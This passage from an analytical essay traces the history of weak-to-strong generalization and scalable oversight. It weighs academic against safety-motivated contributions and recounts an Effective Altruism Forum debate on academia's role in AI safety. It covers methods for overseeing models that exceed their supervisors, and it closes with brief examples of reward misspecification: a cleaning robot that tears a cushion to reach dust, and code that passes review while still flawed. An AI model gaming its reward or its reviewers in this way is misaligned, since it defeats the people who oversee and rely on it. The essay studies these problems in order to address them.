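| 2024 | Lang and colleagues and *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* supply theories | A guarantee for errors that the student can easily copy |

The experiments of 2018 and 2020 came closest to the later problem. Burns and colleagues point out that the student models in those experiments started from random weights and had access to correct labels, whereas their own students were pretrained and saw only the weak labels. Burns and colleagues also wanted a much larger gap in ability between supervisor and student, which they compared to a third-grader supervising a twelfth-grader.

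### Reasons to think academia would have got there

Correct labels are expensive, so researchers had a practical reason to train strong models on weak teachers. The rules used in weak supervision are weak teachers, since a rule that looks for the word "incredible" is far less capable than the pretrained network it trains. Lang and colleagues cite successes with this approach on text, images and medical data from well before 2023. In one medical example from 2019, researchers classified malformed heart valves using MRI scans that nobody had labelled by hand.

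Researchers then began to replace the rules with language models. Lang and colleagues cite ten papers on training one language model on another's outputs. Four appeared in 2021 or 2022, five appeared in 2023, and the tenth is the study by Burns and colleagues. At least two of the early papers had practical aims. Wang and colleagues (2021) titled theirs *Want to Reduce Labeling Cost? GPT-3 Can Help*, and Agrawal and colleagues (2022) extracted information from clinical notes. Lang and colleagues report that in this work the student often outperformed its teacher, even when the teacher was the less powerful model.

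They don't specify which of the ten papers used a weaker teacher. Wang and colleagues more likely trained a small student on a large teacher, since GPT-3 was one of the largest language models of its time. The rules are therefore clearer evidence that researchers were already training strong students on weak teachers for practical reasons.

According to Lang and colleagues, four theory papers published between 2020 and 2022 had in effect proved that a student can correct its teacher's labels, but only under particular assumptions about the data. In two of them, for example, the inputs had to form clusters with a bell-shaped spread. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan had also published a paper on weak supervision in 2022, and a theorem in their 2024 paper generalizes an error bound from it. They were thus already working towards a theory of weak teachers a year before the OpenAI study appeared.

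Older ideas about noise also turned out to apply directly in some cases. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives the example of identifying a car's brand from a photograph. The weak teacher relies on the car's complicated design and the student on its logo, so the teacher's errors from having few labels affect the student almost like independent noise. The resulting error in the student is proportional to d/N, where d measures the complexity of the student's features and N is the number of weak labels.

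The lack of an earlier academic version of the weak-to-strong experiment is also only weak evidence that academia would never have produced one. The experiment requires a pretrained model that already knows much more than its supervisor, and such models had existed for only a few years by 2023. Burns and colleagues designed it to work with any pair of weak and strong models, and EleutherAI later repeated it with open ones, so it doesn't require a company's private models.

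### Reasons to think it would not

Researchers had relied for years on student models that outperformed their weak teachers, but existing theory didn't explain how the students corrected errors in the teachers' labels or why they did well on inputs the teachers hadn't labeled. Lang and colleagues pointed out this gap and gave error bounds that they believed were the first for this kind of training to rest on realistic assumptions. The bounds appeared eight years after data programming and within about a year of the OpenAI experiments.

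The practical motive also gives researchers little reason to study the hardest part of the problem, which is questions that no expert can answer. A team trying to save money on labels can still pay experts to label a small test set. If no expert could answer the questions, the team would have no way to show that its method works, and it would probably have no product that needs such a method.

One test of how much the safety motive mattered is where the questions in later papers came from. Li and Cai cite 17 papers on weak-to-strong generalization or the oversight of AI models. All but the paper by Burns and colleagues date from 2024 to 2026. Of those 16, thirteen appeared at three leading machine learning conferences (seven at ICML, four at NeurIPS and two at ICLR) and three are preprints, so the subject entered mainstream academic research quickly.

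The reasons that researchers gave for working on it varied. The table compares three of the 17 papers with Li and Cai's own.

| Paper | Institutions | Venue | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | OpenAI | ICML 2024 | Aligning superhuman models |
| *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Stanford, Microsoft Research | NeurIPS 2024 | Whether weak models, "like humans", can direct near-superhuman ones |
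| Lang and colleagues | MIT, Northwestern | NeurIPS 2024 | Learning from cheap and possibly wrong labels |
| Li and Cai | Brown (Li only) | None given | Choosing which weak supervisors to train a student on |

Only the Stanford and Microsoft paper clearly takes its question from the OpenAI team. It opens with the difficulty of evaluating and aligning models whose abilities approach or exceed people's. Lang and colleagues start from the cost of labels, but they adopted OpenAI's term, and an OpenAI "Superalignment Fast" grant and the US National Science Foundation both helped fund their work. Their paper may therefore have depended partly on safety funding, even though its motive was practical.

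This sample is too small to show how common each motive is. It is also selective, because Li and Cai chose papers relevant to their own problem, combining supervisors, and Pabbaraju and Mondelli each co-wrote two of them. A list of papers about "weak-to-strong generalization" will also contain almost only work published after Burns and colleagues introduced the term, and will miss work on the same effect under older names such as self-training.

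Stated motives are imperfect evidence. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which is not in the sample, ends with the hope that its theory will help to produce "human-aligned AI systems". A sentence like this may reflect why the researchers did the work, or only how they chose to present it.

### The wider dispute over academia's contribution

By 2020, members of effective altruism, a movement that favours causes few others work on, had often cited estimates that fewer than 100 people worked on AI safety. That year, a PhD student writing as technicalities argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that these estimates left out academics whose research helps with safety even though they have other aims.

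The post put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at between 84,000 and 103,000. By comparison, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, since late 2018. To estimate how much academic work is relevant to long-term safety, the post used the formula

relevant share = C × CS × SL + S × SL

where C is the share of AI research that improves capabilities, CS the part of it that also helps with short-term safety, S the share that is directly about short-term safety, and SL the part of short-term safety work that also helps in the long term. It then assumed that a unit of academic work was 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed at the long-term problem.

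Suppose C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.65%, or 585 out of 90,000 researchers. After the 80% discount, they count as 117 people, slightly more than the 94 on the Alignment Forum. The post reached a similar result, finding that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as EA's. Its author had low confidence in the estimates and did not think they made AI safety a lower priority, because the field was still tiny compared with investment in AI capabilities.

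Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave about a 30% chance that the post was roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought that alignment probably requires very focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would probably not help much with some of its core problems. He estimated that EA researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which would imply a discount of about 93% instead of 80% in the example above. He also noted that the post listed nine academic contributions from two decades, then two from EA researchers in a single year that seemed more important.

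Another commenter argued that a growing field helps with a neighbouring problem at first, but with diminishing returns if the problem is not among the field's main interests. Yet another was unsure whether working without the long-term problem in mind reduces useful output by 10% or by 98%. A 98% reduction would make the 585 academics in the example equivalent to 12 people. In a reply to Shlegeris, technicalities said the two of them might really disagree about how far general AI research skills transfer to alignment.

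The history of weak labels gives some evidence on this question, although the post takes none of its examples from research on noisy or crowdsourced labels. Some of this work transferred well, including the ideas behind the confidence loss and the expansion theory. A 93% discount seems too high for this part of the problem.

Shlegeris's view fits better where overseers share errors that no available expert can recognise. Academic researchers had studied such errors much less than random noise, and their usual remedies need some trusted labels. A single discount averages over these two cases and describes neither well. The post allowed for this, saying that a continuous discount would be misguided if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems.

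### What the safety motive changed

Safety-motivated researchers could have made a difference by asking a new question, by getting results sooner, or by producing results that nobody else would have. The evidence for these effects differs between weak-to-strong theory and scalable oversight.

The best-supported effect on weak-to-strong theory is that the OpenAI team posed the question in a form that others could work on. The team provided a name, an experiment that anyone could repeat, and a measure, the PGR, which later papers adopted. Academics seem to have lacked the question more than the technique. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves the misfit theorem using a standard generalisation of Pythagoras's theorem, so researchers could have found the result years earlier if they had been looking for it.

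The safety motive probably also sped up the development of this theory, perhaps by a few years. More people were using language models to label data, so it was becoming important in ordinary machine learning to know when a student can outperform its teacher, and Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan were already close to that question. There is little evidence that academia would never have produced these results. It might well have developed them for teachers whose labels are cheap and can be checked, and paid less attention to the case where nobody has correct answers.

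Safety researchers made a more distinctive contribution to scalable oversight. Burns and colleagues trace its main ideas to 2018 alignment papers on debate and on breaking problems into parts, and describe that early work as largely theoretical or limited to toy problems. Few companies at the time had a commercial reason to plan for models whose output people could not judge. Academics working on interactive proofs and crowdsourcing had not studied fallible judges evaluating work beyond their ability.

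Sandwiching, the obfuscated arguments problem and prover-estimator debate have no close counterpart in that older work. For these, the evidence supports the claim that nobody would have produced the results by now without a safety motive. It is less clear that nobody else would ever have produced them, since academics had less reason to enter a field where safety researchers were already working.

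Commercial motives may drive more of this research in future. In the discussion of the forum post, the user technicalities quoted an argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel about a robot that cleans houses. If its makers reward it only for removing dust, it might rip apart a couch cushion to get at the dust inside, so they can't sell it until they find a better way to give it goals. Companies that sell AI-written code have a similar reason to improve how they judge it, as long as their customers notice when it fails. That incentive is much weaker for flaws that the code reviewer cannot see, because the company can sell a program that passes review even if it still has those flaws.
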